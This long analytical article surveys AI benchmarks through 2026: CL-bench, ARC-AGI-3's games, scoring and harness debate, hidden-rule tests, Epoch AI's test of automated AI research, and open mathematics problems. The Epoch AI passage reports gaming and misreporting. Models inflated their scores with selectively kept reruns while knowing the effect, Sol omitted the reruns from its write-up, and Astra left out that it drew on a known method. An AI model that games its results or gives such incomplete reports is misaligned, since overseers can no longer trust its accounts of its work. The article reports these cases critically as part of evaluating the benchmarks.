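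Longer contexts make this harder. Most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% of those with contexts over 32,000. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

The main obstacle is probably not that the rules are new. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on regulations, where it could often look up a provision and apply it, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks on invented mathematics, where they had to work out what the definitions imply.

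*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) supports the view that models overlook or mishandle information they are given. It examines about 17,500 requirements that CL-bench answers must meet, and traces 95.5% of them to the task or its context. Most are stated explicitly, and only 0.4% could not be derived from the material. Yet twelve methods meant to help models use a context did little better than putting all of it in the prompt.

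These results are consistent with a model that can learn an individual rule from a prompt but does not reliably find and apply all the rules relevant to a case. Regrading the same answers without the format criteria, and reporting the share of criteria met, would show how much of the low score comes from failing to learn and how much from failing to be thorough.

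## March 2026: ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, is a set of 135 small video games. Players get neither rules nor a goal, whereas in card sorting and CL-bench they know the task from the start. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the first results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%", though the two percentages measure different things.

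### How a game works

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The games are turn-based, so nothing changes until the player acts, and the player can think for a long time without penalty. Each game uses some of seven possible actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any single cell. After each action, the player sees the new grid, sometimes preceded by a short animation. Completing a level opens the next one, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The 25 public games have between six and ten levels each, and *Schema* (2026) gives a total of 183 levels.

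The prompt consists of "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and a few words on how to submit a move. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and models receive the same text and the same list of available actions.

The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, names four abilities that a player needs. Exploration means acting to find things out. Modelling means learning how the game works well enough to predict what each action will do. The earlier ARC puzzles also tested this in their own way. Goal-setting means deciding what to aim for without being told. Planning means choosing a series of moves that leads to the goal, and correcting it when something unexpected happens.

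### A walk through ls20

Each game has a four-character code, because a descriptive name would give away part of the solution. One of the public games, ls20, dates from a preview in July 2025. *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) describes it as a game about finding a path through a map while completing some tasks on the way.

A newcomer sees a dark maze with a few small coloured shapes, a row of purple dots along the top and three red squares in a corner. Pressing an arrow key moves one of the shapes, so the player controls that piece. The purple dots run out as the player moves, which suggests that moves are limited. When the piece passes over a certain object, a symbol elsewhere on the screen changes.

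By now the player can predict some of what the controls do but still does not know the goal. Another part of the map shows a similar symbol with a different shape, and the player can reasonably guess that the two have to match. The player then has to plan a route that passes over the changing object and reaches the target before the moves run out. If the guess is right, the next level appears, which is the only sign of progress the game gives.

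Later levels add complications. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes those in the preview version. The second level introduced objects that top up the supply of moves, the third made the symbol's colour matter as well as its shape, and the last showed only part of the map.

Other games have no piece to steer. In ft09, small patterned tiles indicate which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The player changes the colours by clicking, and later levels add controls that change several tiles at once, according to Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*

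In 2025, Sawtell-Rickson showed ChatGPT a picture of ls20. It listed most of the objects and suggested that the purple dots might be a progress bar, but it mistook the red squares for the buttons that close or minimise a window. After one move, it reported changes that had not happened and missed real ones.

### How the designers kept the games new

The games contain no words, letters or numbers, no recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go". They are meant to require only core knowledge priors, which here include simple physics such as gravity and bouncing.

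Players can still use knowledge from elsewhere. When Sawtell-Rickson wrote a program to play ls20, he noticed he had taken for granted that the purple dots counted moves, would stay in the same place and would gradually disappear. Anyone who has played video games knows such conventions, and language models have read about them.

The designers also compared games with each other and rejected a pair as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This check is weaker than it sounds. If each game needs a 500-line program and 400 of those lines are the same, one program for both takes 600 lines. That is 40% shorter than 1,000, so the pair passes. A program that solves both games can't be shorter than the shortest program for either one alone. If the separate programs are already as short as possible, only games with virtually the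 same solution can fail.

Another check addressed success by luck, which had been a problem in the preview. ARC Prize acknowledged in *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) that players could beat some of the games by brute force. Rudakov and colleagues found that a program making random moves completed six levels of the three hidden preview games, one more than the best entry built on a language model.

For the full release, the designers mapped the states a player can reach in each level and estimated how often random play would win. They set the maximum at one win in 10,000 attempts. Opening levels serve as tutorials and can be easier. For example, a random player wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts.

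That limit rules out lucky wins but not systematic search. Rudakov and colleagues' program completed a median of 30 of the 52 preview levels without learning anything about the games. It recorded which actions it had tried in each state and headed for the nearest untried one. ARC-AGI-3's scoring penalises this kind of play.

The last safeguard is the choice of hidden games. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for the contest. This reverses the balance in ARC-AGI-2, which had about ten public puzzles for every private one. The private games are harder than the public ones for both people and models, and few of their mechanics appear in the public games.

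The designers wanted this difference to make practice on similar tasks less useful than it was for the grid puzzles. Outsiders can't check the difference because they can't see the private games.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize tested people several times a week at a centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants from the general public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 more for each game they solved. Each person could attempt a game only once, for up to 30 minutes.

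The designers considered a game for the test only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level, and they revised games that fell short. As with ARC-AGI-2, "humans score 100%" therefore means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person finishes them all. ARC Prize's figures for the public games show this difference.

| Public game | Attempts | Completed every level |
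|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 |
| ft09 | 10 | 4 |
| g50t | 14 | 3 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 games | 342 | 145 |

People finished the game in 42% of these attempts, and these are the easier games. Players might have done better with stronger incentives. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many players gave up long before the time limit. The $5 bonus also gave them a reason to leave a hard game for an easier one.

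The human result is still good evidence that the games need no special training, which the designers wanted to establish, but ARC Prize scores models on a different scale.

### Counting moves

Models are scored on action efficiency, the number of moves they need to finish a new level compared with a human baseline. Moves made to learn how the game works count as much as moves made to win it. Restarting a level also counts as a move, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out, but reasoning between moves does not affect the score.

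This made a large difference in the preview contest. One entry that searched systematically completed 12 levels in about 278,000 moves and scored 3.64%. An entry built on a language model completed only five levels but scored 8.04%, using about 12,000 moves.

Action efficiency is a rough stand-in for the experience term in Chollet's formula, but it takes no account of what a model practised beforehand.

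If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the model takes *a* moves, then

level score = min( 1.15, (*h*/*a*)² ),

and a level that the model does not complete scores zero. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on, because the later levels require more understanding. The final score is the average over all games.

Here is an invented five-level game in which the model plays well on some levels and fails the last.

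| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Model's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.46 and the weights add up to 15, so the model scores 43% for the game, although it completed four of the five levels. Without the limit of 1.15, it would have earned 1.56 on level 1.

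The score for the whole game is also capped at the completed levels' share of the total weight. The first four levels carry 10/15 of the weight here, so the model could not have scored more than 66.7%, however efficiently it played them.

The paper is inconsistent about the limit of 1.15. Its printed formula, min(1.15, *h*/*a*)², also squares the limit, so a level can score up to 1.32. But its text gives the maximum as 115%, as does *VISTA* (2026), and *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes the official scorer as applying the limit after squaring. In the example, the printed formula would raise the game score by about one point, to 44%.

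### From the second-best player to the median

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best human result, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules in April 2026 after nearly a million runs on the public games. In at least one level, an unlucky choice at the start could prevent a player from finishing in the fewest moves, and with such a demanding baseline, this could severely lower the score.

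The baseline for each level is now the upper median of the players who completed it, which is the third-best result when four or five players finish, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. People who got stuck don't count, so the "median human" on a hard level can be a strong player. For example, only two of the 14 people who tried the game bp35 completed its last level, and the baseline there is the slower of those two.

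The higher limit lets a player make up for a poor result on one level with good results on others. If a player easily beats the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game but takes 20% more moves than the baseline on the fifth, the score is 90% under the old limit and 99.8% under the new one.

ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and models. It released new versions of 15 public games at the same time, so scores on the public set from before and after the update are not strictly comparable.

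### The launch scores and the squared penalty

No model reached 1% on the semi-private games. The first column of the table comes from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the second from the April version of *ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | March 2026, % | April 2026, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
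| Grok 4.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

GPT-5.4's score fell even though the new rules are more lenient, so the rules can't be the only reason for the differences. The gaps between the models are too small for their order to mean much.

Critics objected that the scoring makes models look worse than they are. The pseudonymous writer momom2 argued in *momom2's Shortform* that squaring penalises play below the human level for no good reason, and that the score is informative only when a model is near that level. A model that goes from five times the human number of moves to three times gains only 7 points on a level, from 4% to 11%, while one that goes from one and a half times to the human number gains 56 points.

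The designers thought a simple ratio would be too generous. It would give half marks to a player who needed twice as many moves as people, which they thought made it too hard to tell near-human play from clearly worse play. They also wanted brute force to earn very little, since in real settings each action can take time or carry a risk. These are good reasons to count moves, but they don't establish how steep the penalty should be.

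Even with the squaring, a launch score limits how many games a model could have finished. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline on a level, because a full test costs tens of thousands of dollars. A level completed at that limit earns 4% (one-fifth squared), so a model that finished every game at that pace would score 4% overall. A model that scored 0.5% can therefore have finished at most one game in eight.

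Within that bound, very different performances can produce the same score. If every game had six levels, a model could reach 0.5% by completing only the first level, at human pace, in about one game in ten. Another could reach it by completing the first two levels of seven games in eight at the slowest pace allowed. The first model would have completed about 2% of all levels and the second about 29%. Without squaring, the second would have scored 2.5%. The critics are right that a completion rate should accompany the score, but these models would have been far from finishing the games under any formula.

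The gap between the share of levels completed and the score persists at higher scores. *Workspace Optimization* mentions an agent with a specially built harness that scored 36% after completing 62% of the levels in the public games (113 of the 182 they then had). Part of that gap comes from the extra weight on later levels rather than from squaring.

An average person would also score well below 100% on this scale. momom2 made a very rough estimate of 40% to 80% by reading values off the paper's charts with Claude's help. ARC Prize has published move-by-move recordings of all 342 human attempts at the public games, so anyone could calculate the human average for those games exactly.

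## April to December 2026: how ARC-AGI-3 was passed, and the dispute over test conditions

In May 2026, new models from OpenAI and Anthropic still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Four months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how much of its earlier thinking it could keep between moves. The table shows how the top scores on the semi-private games rose.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score, % |
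|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's own features | 99.9 |

Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The testers had time to run it at only one effort setting, so its 30.2% score may not be its best possible result.

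### Three kinds of error in May

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%, and identifies three recurring errors. The staff wrote down a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did but not its purpose. In the game cd82, the player must turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. By its fourth move, Opus had identified that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key apply paint. It never connected the two observations, and it scored zero.

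Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, the maze in which the player has to match a symbol, for the bat-and-ball game Breakout. Remembering other games hindered the models, much as base-ten habits hinder arithmetic in base nine.

The third error was to win a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its piece. The first level could be won despite this mistake, but the second required pushing pieces and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from its wrong theory.

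The two models also failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a wrong idea and act on it with confidence. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but did not stick to it. In ar25, where pieces move as mirror images, it named the mirror effect and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and Pong. (GPT-5.5's official run returned no reasoning, so this part of the analysis uses a separate run with a prompt that asked for fuller explanations.)

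ARC Prize treated all this as evidence about the models, although the test software was making them do something close to forgetting every plan after each move. A person who forgot plans that way would probably also keep reopening settled questions.

### What a model can keep between moves

On each turn, the model receives the current screen as text, with the level number and the available actions. It must reply with exactly one action, and a click needs two coordinates from 0 to 63, according to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*. The dispute is about what else the harness, the software that runs this exchange, gives back to the model on the next turn.

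Reasoning models think in private before they reply, and ARC Prize's standard harness keeps the reply but discards the reasoning. Suppose that on move 30 a model works out in its reasoning that doors open only when its piece is red, and then replies "left". On move 31 it can look back at the earlier screens and moves, but it has to work out the rule again. If it had added "doors open when red" to its reply, the harness would have kept that note. In June ARC Prize reworded its standard prompt to invite such notes explicitly, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

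The harness also limits how many earlier turns the model can see. In the version that OpenAI examined in July, it dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most the last 42 screens. Some runs last hundreds of moves, so a model on a late level could no longer see how it had won the first one.

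The other set-up, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter harness, uses features that the model's developer built for long conversations. It returns the model's private reasoning to the model on later turns, in a form the testers can't read. When a conversation grows too long, it also uses compaction, which replaces the conversation with a summary, whereas the standard harness cuts off the beginning.

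| | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Current screen and actions | Yes | Yes |
| Notes in the model's replies | Kept | Kept |
| Private reasoning | Discarded after each action | Kept |
| Record too long | Oldest messages dropped | Summary replaces older messages |
| Code and web search | No | No |

### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. It had also beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after its training data ended. The game results made it less likely that Sol was simply bad at games, though the comparison is loose because both games have text and familiar conventions that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out.

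OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company ran them with retained reasoning and compaction, while its output fell to about a sixth. Sol spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch, and it followed more coherent strategies. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

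OpenAI also used ARC Prize's recordings to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on these games. By that estimate, Sol with both settings scored about ten points below the average tester, a much smaller gap than the claim that "humans score 100%" had suggested.

### What counts as a fair test

ARC Prize wants every test-taker, human or machine, to follow the same procedure, and it objects to harnesses built for the test. According to The Decoder's report at the launch, the organisers want to measure the model's intelligence, not that of people who build software for a particular task, and they think a truly general system shouldn't need such help.

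The main example came from early tests with Duke University. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game tr87 under the plain set-up and 97.1% with a harness from Duke. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The tr87 result shows that the model could read the screens and send valid moves. ARC Prize concluded from the bp35 result that a hand-built strategy doesn't carry over to other games.

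Two games are weak evidence for that conclusion. Few people finished bp35 either, so the model may have failed because the game is hard, regardless of the harness. The Duke harness also let the model write and run code, a general tool that could help with games the harness's builders had never seen.

Such harnesses improved quickly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. Sol scored 95.4% with this harness on the public games, up from 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. If a game scored below 80, the system replayed it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which accounts for some of the score. By 29 July a harness by Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati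 had reached 100% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

By midsummer, models that scored under 10% in the official tests could play nearly all the public games well with enough support. It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the models, because anyone who builds a harness can study the public games first. A harness that requires explicit rules and checks them against the record also supplies part of the method the test was meant to detect.

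OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, contain nothing about ARC, any developer can use them, and OpenAI trains its models to work with them. The company argued that when a harness discards a model's reasoning, the score partly reflects the harness. François Chollet largely agreed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but considered it fair to use general settings available to all users. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but was willing to accept it if testers report the settings and the cost.

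The principle that people and models should be tested under identical conditions supports OpenAI's position more than ARC Prize's original set-up. The people in the San Francisco test centre had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thoughts from one key press to the next. The provider adapter is therefore the fairer test for comparing models with people. For comparisons between models, the standard harness has the advantage of giving every company the same interface, though it may favour models that happen to write good notes. ARC Prize has reported both results since September, but still thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

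### GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores and costs on the semi-private games. The table leaves out one effort setting between high and maximum.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
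| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Astra needed little private reasoning with the adapter. Even with reasoning switched off, it scored 34 points above its best result under the standard harness. In games it solved both with and without the adapter, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

In the standard results, scores were twice as high with no reasoning (35.2%) as with low reasoning (17.5%). ARC Prize does not explain this odd result. A model with private reasoning switched off may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. Chance may also play a part, because ARC Prize runs each test only once. For the same reason, the small differences within the adapter column probably mean little.

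Many reports of the launch compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that the like-for-like scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still an eightfold rise in under two months. TNW also objects that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. This objection has limited force because the extra parts are documented features that come with the model's interface.

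### How Astra played

Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand that it made up as it played. In the game s5i5, the player lengthens, shortens and turns coloured parts, and one of Astra's plans reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 are colours, so the plan is to extend one part to length 3, pull another back to length 2, and then shorten the first to length 1. Another note lists the screen coordinates of the buttons that make these changes. In wa30, Astra recorded the turn number, its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing on one line.

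In May, GPT-5.5 had noticed many of the right facts but had not turned them into a plan. Astra's notes show it taking that step, combining separate observations into a model of the game that says which moves to make and in what order. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 had already done this in July, translating games into algebra and working out equations for reflections. ARC Prize chose its examples from successful play, so they don't establish how much the notation itself contributed.

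In a separate test, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox, an isolated space for running code. For tu93, a maze with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, two more for combat and moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

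With the provider adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline (the median for people who finished the level) on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer moves per level.

Leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, to play it about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, the designers had instead expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because a model that solved a game might still need far more exploration than a person. Brute-force programs do still need that extra exploration.

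People are still much cheaper than Astra, whose best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### The standings in December

By December several companies had models that scored near the top of the scale, at least with their own memory features. Faisal gives most of the scores in the next table. The higher score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results page, which doesn't list the harness. If the model's standard score is 81.2%, the higher score must come from the adapter.

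| Model | Standard harness, % | Provider adapter, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

With the adapter, the three models score within three points of each other, so ARC-AGI-3 is saturated for the strongest models eight months after its release. The cap on game scores adds to the saturation by hiding any further improvement.

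Scores on the standard harness are still spread out, and the models rank in a different order. Fable 5.2 comes first and loses the least without its private reasoning, while Gemini 4 Argon loses nearly half its points. All three can play the games when they retain their reasoning, so the standard scores now probably measure how well each model writes notes for itself more than whether it can work out the rules.

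### The offline contest

The 2026 contest tested systems offline on the fully private games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and Fields Model, which won on the grid puzzles, came second. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

Tufa Labs had also won an interim prize in June with a system called The Duck. ARC Prize describes it as a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, that treats each game as a programming problem. It can view the screen as a picture or a grid of characters, can zoom in, and writes Python code to analyse what it finds and choose its moves. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools lowered the model's performance, and credited its progress to better base models and the use of pictures. The second- and third-placed systems in June wrote no code and instead used another open model, Gemma-4-31B, to choose each move from pictures of the game.

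Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, which is separate from the final private ranking. Its agents try a few moves at a time to test an idea about the rules. They save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in ordinary text files, so this information remains available after the earlier conversation is gone, without any private features from a commercial provider. The whole run took nine hours on one graphics processor.

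These scores shouldn't be ranked with the commercial ones, because contest entrants can build any harness they like and run code. But, as with the grid puzzles, the contest scores are the best protected against leaks.

### What remains unexplained

The largest open question is whether the leading models had practised on similar games. A developer could mass-produce small games for training, as with the lookalike grid puzzles. Even if the hidden games are unlike any of these, a model could learn general habits from them that help, such as testing each key once, watching for a bar that runs down, and looking for two symbols that ought to match. Low move counts don't show whether a model had practised, because practice would also reduce the number of moves it needed in a new game.

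On ARC Prize's results page, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%) but very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 (72.4% and 2.6%). Skill at grid puzzles therefore does not account for the gap on ARC-AGI-3. Practice on games could explain it, as could training on other kinds of long agent tasks, which would also teach a model to explore and keep track of what it has found. A difference in harness could also account for some of the gap, since the page doesn't list which one each model used.

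Leaked games are a less likely explanation. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep the semi-private games, though it acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. It checks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games. That comparison is hard to interpret because ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, while the ARC-AGI-3 technical paper describes them as easier. Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, are consistent with the paper's description.

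The contest results make leaks look even less important, since an open model running offline can score over 70% on games that nobody outside ARC Prize has seen. But the results don't rule out that practice helped. One of Frieder's two final entries switched after six hours to weights trained on recordings of the system's own runs, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful play. The winning entries are open source, so researchers can examine how they work, but only the developers of Astra, Fable and Gemini know what games those models played in training.

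## 2024 to 2026: tests that ask for results nobody has published

A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has written down, whatever puzzles or games its developer used for training. Since late 2024 researchers have set models tasks with unpublished answers, from guessing a made-up rule to proving open conjectures. These tests rule out recall of the answer, but a model can still rely heavily on what it has read, because a new proof can consist entirely of textbook steps in an order that no mathematician had tried.

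These tests also need a way to grade without a published answer. An examiner can invent a rule and keep it hidden, run a new training method to see how well it works, or check a proof line by line.

### A hidden rule about lists of numbers

eggsyntax and ncase (2025), in *Numberwang*, tried a very small version of scientific research on 11 language models in December 2024. Each model saw three lists of whole numbers that obeyed a hidden rule. It then proposed five lists of its own, learned which of them obeyed the rule, revised its ideas and tried again. It could do this for up to 19 rounds before stating the rule. The design comes from an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason ran on people.

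For one rule, the examples were (3, 3, 6, 9, 9, 18), (7, 7, 14, 21) and (4, 4, 8). The rule is that each number after the first either repeats the one before it or is the sum of the two before it. A solver might instead guess that every number is a multiple of the first. Every list that obeys the real rule also fits this guess, so testing (5, 5, 10, 15) gets a "yes" and doesn't rule the guess out. Testing (5, 10, 20) does rule it out, because that list fits the guess but gets a "no". A good experimenter looks for lists on which rival guesses disagree.

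The models found 11% of the ten rules on average. Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four, o1-preview found three, and no other model found more than one. Despite repeated instructions, the models did not consistently try to refute their own ideas. When a test contradicted a guess, some models added a special case to the guess instead of giving it up.

In about a quarter of cases, mostly with the smaller models, the software couldn't read the model's output, so some failures were not failures of reasoning. Each model had only one attempt at each rule. Claude 3.6 Sonnet judged the final answers, including its own, with instructions to be fairly lenient. People can struggle with this task too. Only about 20% of Wason's subjects found his single rule, which was the easiest of the ten here, though he had deliberately given them a misleading example.

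Some of the hidden rules were probably not new. One was a variant of the hailstone sequence, a well-known mathematical puzzle, in which each even number is halved and each odd number *n* becomes 5*n* + 1 instead of the usual 3*n* + 1. Models found it easier than eggsyntax and ncase had expected, possibly because they had read about the original. For a larger experiment, the pair planned to generate small worlds at random, with invented objects, properties and operations. For example, a model might discover by experimenting that "splorficating" a "zorple" doubles its "zibblosity". Doubling is a familiar idea, but no training text could contain that law.

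*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) had models work out hidden programs, formal languages and equations. Models that were only shown examples soon stopped improving, well short of what an ideal reasoner could have inferred from the same data. They did better when they could choose their own inputs. Models given another model's experiments did not get the full benefit, which suggests that part of it comes from devising the experiments. *Can LLMs play the game of science* used Eleusis, a card game in which players deduce a secret rule, and found that all 12 models it tested were overconfident. How cautious a model was about committing to a guess affected its score almost as much as its ability to find the rule.

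The *Numberwang* scores are now only of historical interest. ARC-AGI-3 also requires players to form and test guesses, and the leading models of late 2026 work out its unexplained games, usually in fewer moves than people need.

### A training method newer than the training data

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a new technique for post-training. This is much closer to real research than finding a hidden rule about numbers, which is a toy problem with a known answer. For comparison, Epoch AI used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers published SDPO in January 2026, too late for it to be in the training data of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.

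Each model received 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The model had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Epoch AI scored the result as a share of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method. For example, if the existing method had scored 50 and SDPO had scored 70, a new method that reached 53 would have scored 15%.

Sol achieved 15%, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. On a more generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training significantly slower, and part of the gain came from repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Training runs vary by chance, so the best of several will look good even if the method is useless. Both models recognised in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.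 The rest of Sol's gain seems to have come from methods it already had access to.

While Epoch AI was finishing this work, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It didn't mention the technique in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO", so it almost certainly knew the name. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. For these two models, the task had changed from inventing a method to remembering one and making it work, so Owen and Bye don't treat Astra's higher score as evidence of innovation.

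The two spoiled runs complicate the result for the first two models. Astra and Fable 5.1 both fell short of the original paper, as did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's full text. Since a model can fall short even when it has been given the idea, a lack of ideas can't fully explain Sol's 15%. Some of the difficulty lay in carrying out and tuning the experiments.

The comparison is also harsh, because SDPO is a method that worked, and human researchers' failed attempts from the same months are not counted. Nobody knows how often a skilled human team with the same budget would match it. The exercise also covers only one method in one area of machine learning. Epoch AI plans to repeat it with other methods, and will have to, because each method stops being a valid comparison once the next generation of models has been trained on text about it.

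Using unpublished papers avoids that problem for a while. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that had not yet appeared. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that such papers were used because most earlier tests covered only narrow tasks in which success is easy to verify. The drawback is that grading requires judgement, and someone who has already answered a question may be slow to accept a different answer.

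### Open problems in mathematics

The results in mathematics look very different. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 problems. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes such checking.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore made some progress on roughly one problem in eleven, which is a remarkably high rate for open problems. With so few prompts, a human had little opportunity to steer the model to the answer.

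A computer check establishes that a proof is correct, but not that it is new. A problem is called "open" when the people who keep track of it know of no solution, but somebody may have solved it in an obscure journal or an unpublished letter. For famous problems this is very unlikely. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with proving the cycle double cover conjecture. According to the conjecture, if a network stays connected when any single link is cut, one can always choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the loops around the six faces use every edge twice. Mathematicians had looked for a general proof for decades, so Sol is very unlikely to have copied one.

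First Proof, released in February 2026, controlled more directly for earlier solutions. A group of mathematicians posted ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had proved the answers but not published them, and they kept the answers encrypted for a short time while anyone could try the questions. Google DeepMind reported that its research agent, Aletheia, solved six of the ten, according to most of the experts the company consulted. Unlike with an open problem, the examiner has a known solution and some idea of how hard it was to find. The solver also knows that a proof exists and that somebody found it recently, a hint that a working mathematician doesn't get.

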